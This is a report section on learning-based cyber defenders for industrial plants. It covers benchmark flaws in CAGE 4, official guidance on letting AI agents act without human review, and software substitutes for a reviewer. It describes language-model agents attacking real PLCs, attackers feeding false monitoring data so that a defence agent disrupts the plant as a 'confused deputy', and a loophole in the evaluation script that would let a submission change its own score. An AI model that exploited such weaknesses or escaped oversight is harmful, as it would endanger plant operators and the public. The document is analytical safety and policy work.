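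Researchers can test a defender on real controllers without risking a real process by using a hardware-in-the-loop testbed, in which physical programmable logic controllers (PLCs) control a simulated plant. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes one whose industrial controllers take over functions of a simulated nuclear power plant, such as regulating the water level in a steam generator. The controllers behave as they would in a real plant, including any faults and quirks. This would be a good way to find out what a reset does to a running process, but the published description covers studies of attacks, not a learning defender.

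Researchers have tested attacking agents more thoroughly on this kind of equipment. *PLCBench* (2026) tested language-model agents against real PLCs in the laboratory and found that the agents could carry an attack through to physical effects, though not reliably.

The tests of learning defenders that come closest to a working plant are from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), the British programme behind the ship and truck defenders. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that the ship team was working with the government's defence laboratory to deploy its defenders on a proxy for a Royal Navy platform management system. The newsletter describes this as probably a world first for military OT, so it is very likely the demonstration that Frazer-Nash announced later that year.

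The proxy contains PLCs, operator screens and the associated software, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, the slides for a 2024 conference talk by Miles and Farmer. A software layer between the proxy and the defenders turns abstract responses such as "contain" into real commands, and real signals into the kind of observation that the defenders trained on. Much of the modelling gap lies in this layer, because a response that is a single step in the simulator may need several commands on the proxy, any of which could fail.

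The team had already met some of these difficulties in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the same conference, reports that the ship defenders could still learn successful policies when each response had only a 50 per cent chance of working. They struggled in the hardest scenarios, which the paper attributes to late, false and missed alerts and to uncertainty about whether a response had worked. Training on gradually harder scenarios and ruling out invalid actions helped a great deal. Neither the slides nor the newsletter gives any scores from the proxy itself.

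ARCD also tried a defender that needs no training, a GPT-4 agent given a written description of the situation. According to Frazer-Nash, it won 90 per cent of its episodes in the ship simulator. Such an agent can't learn faulty behaviour from a simulator, but on a ship it would still need the translation layer and face the same delays.

The programme's "first aid" defender, VIRA, contained an attack on a testbed with a small robot and was later tried on a military drone system. The newsletter reports that initial field trials "showed successful integration for cyber responses". This suggests that VIRA could carry out its responses on the drone system, but there are no published figures for how often it chose the right response or how its responses affected a drone in flight.

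ARCD's most systematic attempt at transfer moved defenders from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, an environment of virtual machines and hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this had some success but required much engineering. A plant operator would probably face similar work at each new site, because every plant has its own equipment, alerts and procedures for taking a controller out of service.

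## How benchmark scores are produced and what they leave out

Few learning agents for cyber defence have run on physical equipment, so researchers mostly compare them by their scores in shared simulators. The best-known scores come from the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) challenges. These are organised by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. TTCP released the first challenge in August 2021 and the fourth in February 2024.

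Each challenge sets a problem in the CybORG simulator, and teams submit defenders to a public leaderboard. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first two problems as protecting a small enterprise network, and the third as using several defenders to protect a network of drones. The top entries in the third challenge relied on hand-written heuristics rather than learning, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023).

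### From penalties to a score

CAGE 4 is set at a military base that coordinates drone patrols. TTCP's official description, *CAGE Challenge 4*, divides the network into a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor network that controls the drones. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone, with one defender per zone. A fifth defender covers the headquarters, and the contractor network has no defender. The attacker starts in the contractor network and always keeps a foothold.

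The number of machines varies by episode, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user computers in each zone. Simulated users do local work or contact servers. About 1 per cent of their actions set off a false alert, and users occasionally let the attacker in by opening a phishing email.

An episode has three phases: a quiet period, a mission in the first deployed network (A) and a mission in the second (B). The penalties change with the phase.

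| Event | Operational zone A, quiet period | Operational zone A, during its mission | Contractor network, quiet period | Contractor network, during either mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's local work fails | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A user can't reach a service | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The attacker disrupts a machine, or a user reaches a compromised service | 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker disrupts one machine in operational zone A during that zone's mission, and two users there and one at headquarters can't do their local work. The five defenders lose 10 + 2 × 10 + 1 = 31 points in that step, and they share the loss regardless of which of them was responsible.

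The evaluation script runs 100 episodes of 500 steps, always against the same scripted attacker. If *r*ᵢ,ₜ is the reward at step *t* of episode *i*, the score is

score = (1/100) · Σᵢ Σₜ *r*ᵢ,ₜ.

The leaderboard ranks defenders by this mean alone. A score of −190 is an average loss of 0.38 points per step.

### Reproducing the reference defenders

Rice and colleagues used the hand-written attacker that multiplied two defenders' losses by about six as part of a wider audit of what a CAGE 4 score measures. They first checked whether they could reproduce the published scores of those two defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert.

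Repeat runs came close to the published scores. KEEP averaged −191.34 over four runs of 100 episodes, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, compared with −129.53. The scores of −187 and −136 in the earlier comparison of attackers each came from a single run.

Researchers use KEEP and H-MARL Expert as reference defenders because their code and trained policies are public, not because they scored best. KEEP finished fifth of 14 on the leaderboard, and none of the four teams above it released a defender that others could run. H-MARL Expert appeared after the challenge, and its score would have placed it third.

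### Commands that disappear

In CAGE 4, restoring a machine takes five steps, removing malicious processes takes three, and analysing a machine or placing a decoy takes two. TTCP tells defenders to wait for one action to finish before starting another, but the simulator doesn't enforce this. If a defender issues a new command while busy, the simulator discards it without an error message and records that the defender did nothing.

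The simulator also deducts one point for every restore a defender orders, even if the simulator discards the order. TTCP's published penalties don't include this deduction, and the standard observation doesn't show whether the defender is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert include their own checks to make their defenders wait. Rice and colleagues measured the effect of these checks by switching them off.

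| Defender | Score with the check | Score without it | Restores per episode sent while busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

H-MARL Expert's loss more than doubled, although the simulator carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes and nothing on the network changed. The whole difference came from restores that the simulator never carried out.

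Defenders without such a check could easily lose points this way. Rice and colleagues point to a language-model defender by Castro and colleagues (2025). Of 499 decisions from one episode, 101 belonged to a group in which the model wrote that its decoy action was still in progress but ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator discards such orders, so counting the defender's orders would overstate the number of actions it carried out.

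The penalty for restoring matters even for defenders that wait. Against the stock attacker, KEEP orders about 77 restores per episode, and the penalties make up 41.4 per cent of its loss. H-MARL Expert orders about 37, which make up 27.3 per cent of its loss. H-MARL Expert led by 50.89 points in the single runs, and 40.3 of those points came from restoring less often. That may be a real advantage, since restores interrupt people's work, but the simulator already deducts points separately when users can't work.

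### How much of a score is luck

KEEP gives each action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it doesn't always take the action it rates highest. The evaluation script fixes the random numbers used to generate the network and its events, but not those used to choose actions, so the same defender can score differently each time it is evaluated.

Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios. When they repeated a scenario, its score varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The scenarios themselves differed in difficulty with a standard deviation of only 21.03. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own draws is therefore

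59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 0.889,

or 88.9 per cent. A few erratic scenarios contribute a good deal to this figure, but without the five most variable ones it is still 72 per cent.

Averaging over 100 episodes still leaves a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two runs of the same policy differed by as much as 14.9 points. The top two leaderboard entries, at −113.81 and −118.46, are only 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, each would need about 1,500 episodes for that gap to reach two standard errors. The 50-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is too large to be explained by this random variation.

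The CAGE 2 leaderboard was better in this respect because it used 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length and published confidence intervals.

Random draws also mean that KEEP could respond differently to the same alerts in use. Operators would probably want the same response every time, which means always taking the most probable action. When Rice and colleagues set KEEP to do this, its score fell from −187 to −552. The leaderboard doesn't list which setting each defender used.

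Chance in training also affects scores. KEEP's released training program used a single network layout and discarded four-fifths of the episodes it generated. Rice and colleagues changed it to use varied layouts and to generate only the episodes it learned from, then trained KEEP from scratch three times with different random seeds. The three policies scored −190, −219 and −317. The first matched the released policy, but someone who had trained only the third might have concluded that the design was poor. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so some of the spread may reflect how quickly each one learned.

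### When a supervisor seems to do harm

Rice and colleagues nearly drew wrong conclusions about supervision because of the discarded commands. Their supervisor is the rule with perfect information that recovered much of the defenders' extra loss under the hand-written attacker, and it waits at least 32 steps before giving the same defender another order.

In the first version, the rule sent each order immediately, even if the defender was busy. In the second, which used "held" delivery, it sent orders only when the defender was idle. The table shows how each version changed the defenders' scores against the stock attacker.

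| Delivery of orders | Change for KEEP | Change for H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −12.8 | −24.3 |
| Held until idle | +12.5 | +3.3 |
| Benefit of holding | 25.3 | 27.6 |

A supervisor with perfect information appears to make both defenders worse under immediate delivery. With held delivery, it helps KEEP slightly, but the experiment detected no gain for H-MARL Expert. A smaller total penalty for restores accounts for nearly half of KEEP's benefit from held delivery and three-quarters of H-MARL Expert's.

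The delivery method matters far more against the impact-focused attacker. Holding orders improved the score by 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert. With immediate delivery, the simulator carried out 60.5 per cent of the orders to KEEP and 35.8 per cent of those to H-MARL Expert, whose agents were busy more often. The rule then recovered 49 per cent of the extra loss for KEEP and 14 per cent for H-MARL Expert. The researchers first concluded that hierarchical defenders were harder to direct, but most of the difference in recovery disappeared when they held the orders.

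### Five things to disclose

Rice and colleagues then read five published sets of CAGE 4 results, including the leaderboard, and found that none provided enough information for a fair comparison. One paper, for example, compared its team of seven defenders with teams of five. They ask anyone who publishes a score to disclose five things:

1. **Artifact:** the exact trained policy and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy.
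2. **Sampling and spread:** how the defender picks actions from its probabilities, which random seeds the test used, how many episodes it ran, and what the reported spread measures.
3. **Criterion and scenario:** what the researchers scored, by which rule and in which scenario. If they report the accuracy of responses, they should define a correct one.
4. **Adversary:** which attacker the defender faced.
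5. **Counting:** whether action counts cover orders or completed actions, how many restores the defender ordered and completed, and whether the simulator charged for all of them.

This is a sensible minimum, and most of it would fit in a paragraph, but it can't fix the simulator. Rice and colleagues also want TTCP to return an error when it discards a command, penalise only accepted restores and show defenders when they are busy. The evaluation script also adds up the rewards that the submitted code returns, so a submission could change its own score. A user reported this weakness on the project's issue tracker.

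The audit covers one simulator and two learned defenders. Rice and colleagues don't know whether other simulators discard commands in the same way.

### Eleven pitfalls in 66 papers

Problems like these are common in research that applies deep RL to security. McFadden and colleagues searched three databases and found 1,603 papers. They kept those from leading venues or with more than ten citations a year, removed off-topic papers, and were left with 66 from 2018 to 2025. Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 pitfalls. They agreed on 81.5 per cent of the judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder verdict when the evidence was unclear.

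| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers, fully | Papers, partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | The paper leaves the states, actions, rewards or transitions unclear | 4 | 35 |
| Incorrect modelling | The decision problem doesn't match the security task | 17 | 6 |
| Partial observability | The method ignores the fact that some information is hidden | 20 | 20 |
| Missing settings | The paper omits training settings that others need to repeat the work | 21 | 24 |
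| No variance analysis | The researchers don't examine how results vary between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| Unproven convergence | Training may have stopped before the policy settled | 28 | 19 |
| Weak motivation | The paper doesn't justify using RL instead of simpler methods | 8 | 21 |
| Unclear source of gains | The improvement may come from extra information or actions, not learning | 15 | 18 |
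| Oversimplified environment | The test is too simple to represent the real task | 12 | 15 |
| Unrealistic assumptions | Real systems can't meet the method's requirements | 10 | 9 |
| Ignored change | The method assumes that attackers and networks stay the same | 23 | 13 |

Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 if partial cases are counted as whole ones and about three if only full cases are counted, which is still a lot for papers that appeared in leading venues or are widely cited.

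The survey is only indirect evidence about defenders for physical systems. Of its 66 papers, seven concern autonomous cyber defence and four concern the security of cyber-physical systems, but McFadden and colleagues don't publish separate results for either group. They also excluded systems with several learning agents, which rules out the CAGE 4 defenders and the pair on the ship.

Omitting variance analysis is especially serious for defenders in this field, as KEEP's three training runs show. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They also recommend reporting results from the worst runs, which matter more than the average when one failure could stop a plant.

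Researchers can test how much of a defender's score comes from learning by replacing the trained policy with one that chooses at random from the same actions. Mern and colleagues' random baseline, for example, scored within 4 per cent of their learned defender. Without that comparison, readers might have credited learning with most of the result.

Oversimplified environments can hide large weaknesses in agents. In a web-security experiment in the survey, trained agents found nearly 89 per cent of the flaws in simple test cases. In harder cases, where the software cleaned its inputs, an agent trained on both kinds of case found 41 per cent, and one trained only on simple cases found 30 per cent.

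McFadden and colleagues also trained 20 defenders in MiniCAGE with PPO's default settings, and 20 more for each of three variants, each with one setting changed. After 2.5 million steps, the average scores differed widely. Defenders with the default settings or a different clipping limit had roughly levelled off, while those with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving. Comparing scores at that point would partly measure how fast defenders learn under each configuration.

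Early in training, at 500,000 steps, a good run with the changed learning rate would have made that variant look second best of the four, although its average was lower.

The other two experiments changed the attacker or the order of moves after training, and both changes could cause large losses. Training with a random order of moves did not give the best results, even though it seems the obvious way to prepare a defender for an uncertain order.

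| Order in training | Attacker moves first in the test | Defender moves first in the test | Random order in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

When the order of moves was random, defenders that had always moved second in training did better than defenders trained with a random order. One explanation is that moving second is harder, so those defenders learned strategies that also worked when they moved first. The experiment covers only one small network, but it suggests that varied training isn't always better than consistently difficult training.

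### What a plant operator would still not know

Even a reproducible CAGE 4 score would leave out most of what matters in a physical plant. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, presents the challenge as a test of defenders for an enterprise network. The scenario includes drones, but the network that controls them has no defender. That network's penalties are also zero during both missions, so an attacker could disrupt drone control then without directly changing the score.

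Because the simulator doesn't model a physical process, it deducts one point for restoring any machine, and deducts more only if a user's work fails. It also measures time in steps rather than seconds, so nobody can compare its five-step restore with the 13 seconds a filling tank might have before it overflows.

An average score can hide rare, severe losses. Over 100 episodes, a defender that loses 190 points every time has the same average as one that loses 150 points in 99 episodes and 4,150 in the last. This matters for KEEP, whose score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 36.5 points in a typical scenario and 335.4 in the most erratic one.

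The CybORG score doesn't show where the damage happened. CybORG has a function that should break the reward down by machine, but it fails with an error, and the evaluation script doesn't record the reward at each step. An operator who wanted to know whether the defender had protected the important machines would have to modify the software.

Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, simplified the states and actions of CAGE-2 and tracked important events within episodes. This made it easier to see where two of the submitted defenders succeeded and failed.

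Rice and colleagues compared KEEP's restores with the attacker's true position. Only 45.6 per cent were on machines that the attacker held. That is better than chance, since the attacker held 18.9 per cent of the defended machines on average, but about 42 restores per episode were still unnecessary. If a restore counts as correct whenever the machine has had an alert since its last clean-up, the figure rises to 71.6 per cent, because many of those alerts were false or out of date. An operator should ask for the figure based on the attacker's true position, and for a separate count of the restores that would affect controllers.

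DSTG, the Australian defence science agency whose researchers helped create CAGE 4, presents the challenge as a way to encourage research and says more is needed before autonomous cyber operations can become an operational capability. The benchmark is useful for that purpose because researchers can repeat an attack thousands of times and compare designs under the same conditions. To approve a defender for a particular plant, an operator would need tests with that plant's equipment and process, and safety limits that the defender must meet regardless of its average score.

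## Letting the defender act without human review

Even after a defender has passed its tests, the plant's operator has to decide which responses it may carry out without asking anyone. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) distinguishes three arrangements in its interim advice on AI agents, according to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*:

- Human in the loop: a person approves each action before it happens.
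- Human on the loop: the agent acts by itself, while a person watches and can intervene.
- Human out of the loop: nobody reviews what the agent does.

A single defender can have more autonomy for some responses than for others. The British "first aid" defender, VIRA, triggers some containment actions itself and recommends others to an operator.

A person on the loop offers less protection when responses are fast. If a reset takes 30 seconds, the person watching has less than 30 seconds to notice it, judge it and stop it, and stopping it partway may be worse than letting it finish, so in practice the person reviews the reset afterwards.

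### The case for acting alone

The case for autonomy is strongest where no one is available to approve the defender's actions. A military vehicle whose communications are jammed can't reach an analyst, and many pumping stations have no permanent staff. If the defender has to wait for approval, an intruder can act unopposed until the link returns or someone arrives.

Speed is the other main argument. In July 2026, the NCSC said that attackers using AI can do some things in minutes that once took weeks, and that fully autonomous attacks were coming, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. In the laboratory, Booz Allen's agents took about 16 minutes to reach an industrial control network.

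The water-tank model leaves even less time, because a direct attacker corrupts a tank one minute after gaining access to a host, and the reset takes half of that minute. No operator could investigate an alert that quickly. The defender could ask for approval earlier, while the intruder is still scanning, but its evidence would be weaker.

So far the argument from speed rests more on what AI can do than on what intruders have done. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned in June 2026 that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. That was only three months after the Five Eyes warning, and the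 NCSC has since warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

Safety systems in plants already shut down equipment without human approval, and some office networks automatically isolate machines by following a playbook. These precedents support automatic response in general, but they are little evidence about whether a learned policy should choose the response. Engineers can list and test each condition that trips a conventional safety system, which nobody can do for a neural network that takes 34 probabilities as input.

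### Chismon's case for a human decision

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues against letting the defender act without human review. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Martin summarises the three-part argument that follows.

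An attacker usually knows whether an action worked, because the exploit succeeds or the malware connects back to the attacker. Automated tools do well with such clear feedback, but defenders often lack it. If a defender resets a workstation and nothing bad happens afterwards, the reset may have removed an intruder or interrupted a healthy machine.

Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty in training because the simulator tracks the intruder's location, so the reward can be calculated exactly. The difficulty returns in operation, because a frozen policy can run without a reward, but its operators can't easily tell how well it works without one. The physical process gives some feedback, such as a tank overflowing, but only after the defence has failed.

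The second part of the argument is that a failed defensive action can break the system it was meant to protect, while a failed attack may achieve nothing. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down remote access and a firewall rule that stops a business function.

Finally, someone has to answer for the outcome. Chismon warns that if a botched response stops the company's IT, the board may think it hardly better than an attack, except that it can hold the defenders responsible. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action, and that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy.

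The argument is convincing as a description of the present, but it doesn't show that human approval always leads to less harm. People make mistakes on live systems too. In the Swedish cyber-range test, even the human defenders did no better than doing nothing against one of the attackers. Accountability also doesn't require a person to approve every action. A manager can answer for the decision to let a defender make certain resets, as an engineer answers for the settings of a safety system, but only if the manager can roughly predict what the defender will do.

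### Five tests applied to two resets

Chismon's NCSC post suggests starting automation with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. It offers five tests for judging the risk of automating a task: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

The table applies these words, in their ordinary sense, to two responses from Le and Stadler's water-tank plant. The judgements are illustrative and do not come from the NCSC or Le and Stadler.

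| Test | Resetting a supervisory host | Resetting a tank process |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much of the plant the response touches | One of three hosts that can control both tanks | One tank, though all three hosts lose contact with its controller until they learn its new address |
| Impact: how much harm a mistake could do | Operators lose one screen, or an engineer loses some work | Pumps and valves may run without control, and the tank may overflow |
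| Criticality: how much the plant depends on the target | The other two hosts can take over | The tank has only one controller |
| Predictability: how well anyone can foresee the result | Usually similar each time | Depends on the water level, which the defender can't see |
| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm | The host comes back after it reboots | The controller comes back, but the spilled water doesn't |

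Based on these judgements, an operator might let the defender reset a supervisory host by itself but require approval to reset a tank process. The defender's own penalties for the two actions differ by only one point, with 2 for the host and 3 for the tank process.

The answer for the host, however, assumes that another host is working and isn't controlled by an intruder. If the defender has just reset the other two, a third reset could leave the operators with no view of the plant. A reset can also have unexpected effects. Restarting one Windows computer at the Hatch nuclear plant led to a 48-hour shutdown. An operator would need to try the reset on the actual equipment before trusting the left-hand column.

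All five tests concern the risk of acting. Waiting for approval also has a price, and a simple calculation can include both. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed response is justified, *D* the harm a real intruder does while the defender waits for an answer, *H* the harm of an unnecessary response, and *c* the share of unnecessary responses that the reviewer would stop. Acting without approval leads to less expected harm if

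*pD* > (1 − *p*)*cH*.

Suppose that waiting for human review lets an intruder do 30 units of harm, an unnecessary response does 100, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of unnecessary responses. If the defender is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting adds an average of 0.8 × 30 = 24 units of harm and prevents 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18, so the defender should act without review. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, waiting adds 18 units and prevents 36, so it should ask first. The calculation favours review because it assumes that the reviewer never blocks a necessary response.

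For a tank process, both *D* and *H* could include a flood. A reset is dangerous, but leaving a corrupted controller in charge may be just as dangerous. The better choice would often depend on the water level, which the defender doesn't have.

### Cyber Shield and its critics

The NCSC, Chismon's own agency, is building the kind of system that the post says is not ready. Its *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response", in which red agents would look for weaknesses and blue agents would defend against threats, across government networks and critical infrastructure.

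Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* gives more detail of the plan from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer. The agents would act within limits set by the systems' owners, the government or regulators, but would not necessarily need a person to intervene. They would have to be reliable enough to make significant changes in real time, and able to explain their actions. Each organisation would keep control of its own agents, which would share what they learned. The NCSC wants to start with a few government and infrastructure partners, in the areas where the agents could help soonest.

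The plan and the post are compatible if Cyber Shield is a research programme with a distant goal. Chismon says that agentic defence will take time and that organisations can't just wait for it, and the NCSC promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence as part of the programme. But the case for Cyber Shield is that defenders soon need to respond at machine speed, while Chismon thinks a person still has to weigh each action. The NCSC hasn't shown how a response can meet both requirements.

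One planned function would automatically block known malicious domains across the country. Blocking a domain is easy to reverse and far milder than resetting a controller, but one wrong entry on the blocklist could cut every participating organisation off from a service at once.

The critics quoted in Computer Weekly mostly welcome the idea but doubt that it can be delivered. A director at Illumio argues that old infrastructure and slow patching will keep defence well below machine speed, and that the agents could amplify existing weaknesses if identity and data quality are poor. Immersive's Kevin Marriott asks whether anyone will act on what the agents find. CybaVerse's Michael Jepson points out that most victims fall to weak passwords and bad configuration rather than to sophisticated AI attacks.

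These doubts are reasonable, especially for plants with 20-year-old equipment. But all the critics work for security companies, which have an interest in how the government spends its money. The critics also say little about Chismon's main worry, that an agent could work as designed and take down the wrong system.

### What official guidance would allow

In December 2025, the US agency CISA and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises plant owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, because of both safety and delay. It also warns that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. If such a system changes control logic, it advises owners to add points where a person can step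 in, such as safety thresholds or readings from a separate sensor.

The guidance's strongest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This would count against a language-model defender that could reset controllers. A small learned policy like the water-tank defender is not a language model, but the guidance covers machine learning generally, so its advice on active control still applies.

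CISA also prefers network designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in, and this may matter just as much. A defender outside the plant network could then analyse alerts and recommend a response, but it couldn't reset anything. Placing it inside would let it do so, but would add one more component to secure on the most sensitive part of the network. The document's table of AI uses lists autonomous defence for both OT and IT under the enterprise levels, rather than beside the controllers.

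Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its Five Eyes counterparts published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The guidance, which mainly concerns agents built on language models, tells organisations to use such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A person should approve any action for which an error would do serious harm, such as "system resets". The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

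Six of the water-tank defender's seven responses are resets, and the seventh is to do nothing. Under this guidance, the defender could only recommend these responses, not carry them out. That seems too strict for the supervisory hosts, since the guidance also tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The guidance also suggests giving an agent more independence as evidence about it accumulates, and withdrawing that independence after failures. As a practical version of this, the NCSC's interim advice is to run agents in office hours first, and at nights and weekends only once the controls have been shown to work.

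Neither document is binding, and neither was written for a learning defender in a water plant. Le and Stadler found that OT security guidelines leave response largely to operators, and CISA notes that current technical standards for AI mostly concern IT. An engineer seeking to certify an autonomous defender for a plant would have no obvious standard to use.

### Technical substitutes for a reviewer

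If a person can't check every response, software might check some of them. One approach is to restrict what the defender can do. C-MADF, the framework that *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes, works in four stages:

1. It learns a causal model from past logs, meaning a model of which events bring about which others.
2. It turns the model into a map of permitted steps. The defender can move only along this map, so it can't take a disruptive action before it has gathered the required evidence.
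3. Two policies consider each permitted step. One looks for threats, and a more cautious one challenges its proposals. The paper calls the cautious one a red-team policy, although it doesn't attack anything.
4. A score combines the quality of the explanation, the strength of the evidence and the agreement between the policies. It helps determine whether the system acts or refers the case to a person.

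On a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, C-MADF had a false-positive rate of 1.8 per cent, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three earlier methods. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that were real attacks, was 99.7 per cent, and it caught 96.1 per cent of the attacks.

The precision would be much lower in a plant. Together, the three figures imply that about 86 per cent of the test cases were attacks. If only 1 case in 100 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of

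(0.01 × 0.961) / (0.01 × 0.961 + 0.99 × 0.018) = 0.35,

so about two of every three flagged cases would be false. With *p* at 0.35, the earlier example comes down heavily on the side of asking first: waiting would lose 10.5 units of harm and save 58.5. CISA makes the same point in general terms when it asks owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones.

These figures also measure how well C-MADF classifies recorded traffic, which doesn't react and so can't show what a response would have done to the network. Hammar and colleagues proved for CAGE-2 that observations alone can't reveal the effects of a defender's responses. C-MADF's causal model is learned from old logs, so it may put the steps of an investigation in a sensible order and still be wrong about what a reset does.

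Another approach is to check each proposed action against written safety constraints. If *A*ₛ is the set of actions that pass the check, the defender chooses with probabilities

π′(*a* | *o*) = π(*a* | *o*) / Σ π(*a*′ | *o*), with the sum over all *a*′ in *A*ₛ,

and never chooses any other action. Suppose the policy gives a tank reset a probability of 0.6, a host reset 0.3 and waiting 0.1. If the tank reset fails the check, the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

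For a tank that overflows at a level of 100, the check on a reset might be

level + rate of rise × duration of the reset < 100.

In the earlier example of a filling tank, the check would block a 30-second reset at the faster rate of rise, because the level could reach 125. It would allow the reset at the slower rate, because the level would reach only 84.5. Abdi and colleagues' 2017 restart conditions are a stricter check of this kind, because they must hold even if an intruder does the worst possible thing until the restart is complete.

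Designers can add the check after training or train the defender with it in place. A policy trained without the check may have relied on tank resets, and its second choice could be poor when the check blocks one. If the check is active during training, the defender learns the best strategy the constraints allow. Miles, Farmer and colleagues did something similar when they ruled out invalid actions, and their ship defenders benefited.

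For a physical plant, constraint checks are the most promising substitute for human review, because engineers can write and inspect them without understanding the neural network. The checks need a trustworthy reading of the water level, which an intruder who controls the PLC may be able to falsify. The defender may also have no action that satisfies the constraint. When a corrupted controller is filling the tank, resetting the controller and leaving it alone may both break the constraint, so someone must decide beforehand which is worse.

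The remaining approach is escalation, in which the defender handles clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a person. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents stop and escalate by default when they are uncertain. Stopping is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but a defender that stops leaves the intruder unopposed until someone responds.

Escalation also depends on the defender detecting its own uncertainty. The water-tank defender's belief filter gives zero probability to anything its attacker model rules out, so an unfamiliar attack could leave it confident but wrong. Disagreement between C-MADF's two policies may be a better indicator of uncertainty, but both policies use the same evidence, so false evidence could mislead both.

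### Provoking the defender

An intruder may be able to break a plant by misleading its automated defender. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes attackers who manipulate monitoring data so that automated defences overreact. It warns that AICA-type agents could cause their own denial of service if there are no constraints on how they investigate.

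ASD's ACSC describes a similar danger as a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into misusing its wide powers. In its example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action. If a defence agent had authority to reset every controller in a plant, an attacker who manipulated it could use that authority.

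The experimental evidence for provoked outages is indirect. Han and colleagues' intruder degraded what a defender learned by making clean machines look compromised, but it was trying to reach a server, not cause an outage. In the Swedish cyber range, nobody tried to provoke the best trained defender, but ordinary staff work set off false alerts, and most of the defender's loss against one attacker came from its own responses. An attacker who set off false alerts deliberately could plausibly cause more disruption than routine work did.

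Human approval helps here because a person can telephone the control room and ask whether anything is wrong. Limiting the defender's powers also helps. ASD's ACSC recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and restricting them automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. A defender that can reset only one supervisory host at a time can't shut down the plant, however badly someone misleads it, but it also can't do much against an intruder who controls all three hosts.

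### Whether a supervisor can keep up

A defender that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it wrongly proposed a reset in 1 per cent of them, its supervisor would receive about 29 unnecessary requests a day, which would take nearly five hours to investigate at ten minutes each. The supervisor would soon be tempted to approve every request, and the review would then no longer prevent mistakes. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment manually.

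When an agent acts by itself, its supervisor has fewer requests to answer but more to watch. ASD's ACSC acknowledges that agents can outpace human monitoring, and suggests using other agents to check their work. It would require several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and add human approval for high-stakes ones. A second agent can catch a fault in the first, but in the water-tank plant both would receive the same six packet counts, so they could easily make the same mistake.

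Waiting for a person can still be worthwhile. In the Swedish cyber range, the two people who faced the more random attacker lost about a third as many points as the best of the trained defenders. But the physical process can leave no time for approval. In Abbas and colleagues' failed recoveries, the median time left at detection was between 5 and 18 seconds. Responses that fast have to come from automatic protection that engineers have designed and tested in advance, whether or not the plant also has a learning defender.

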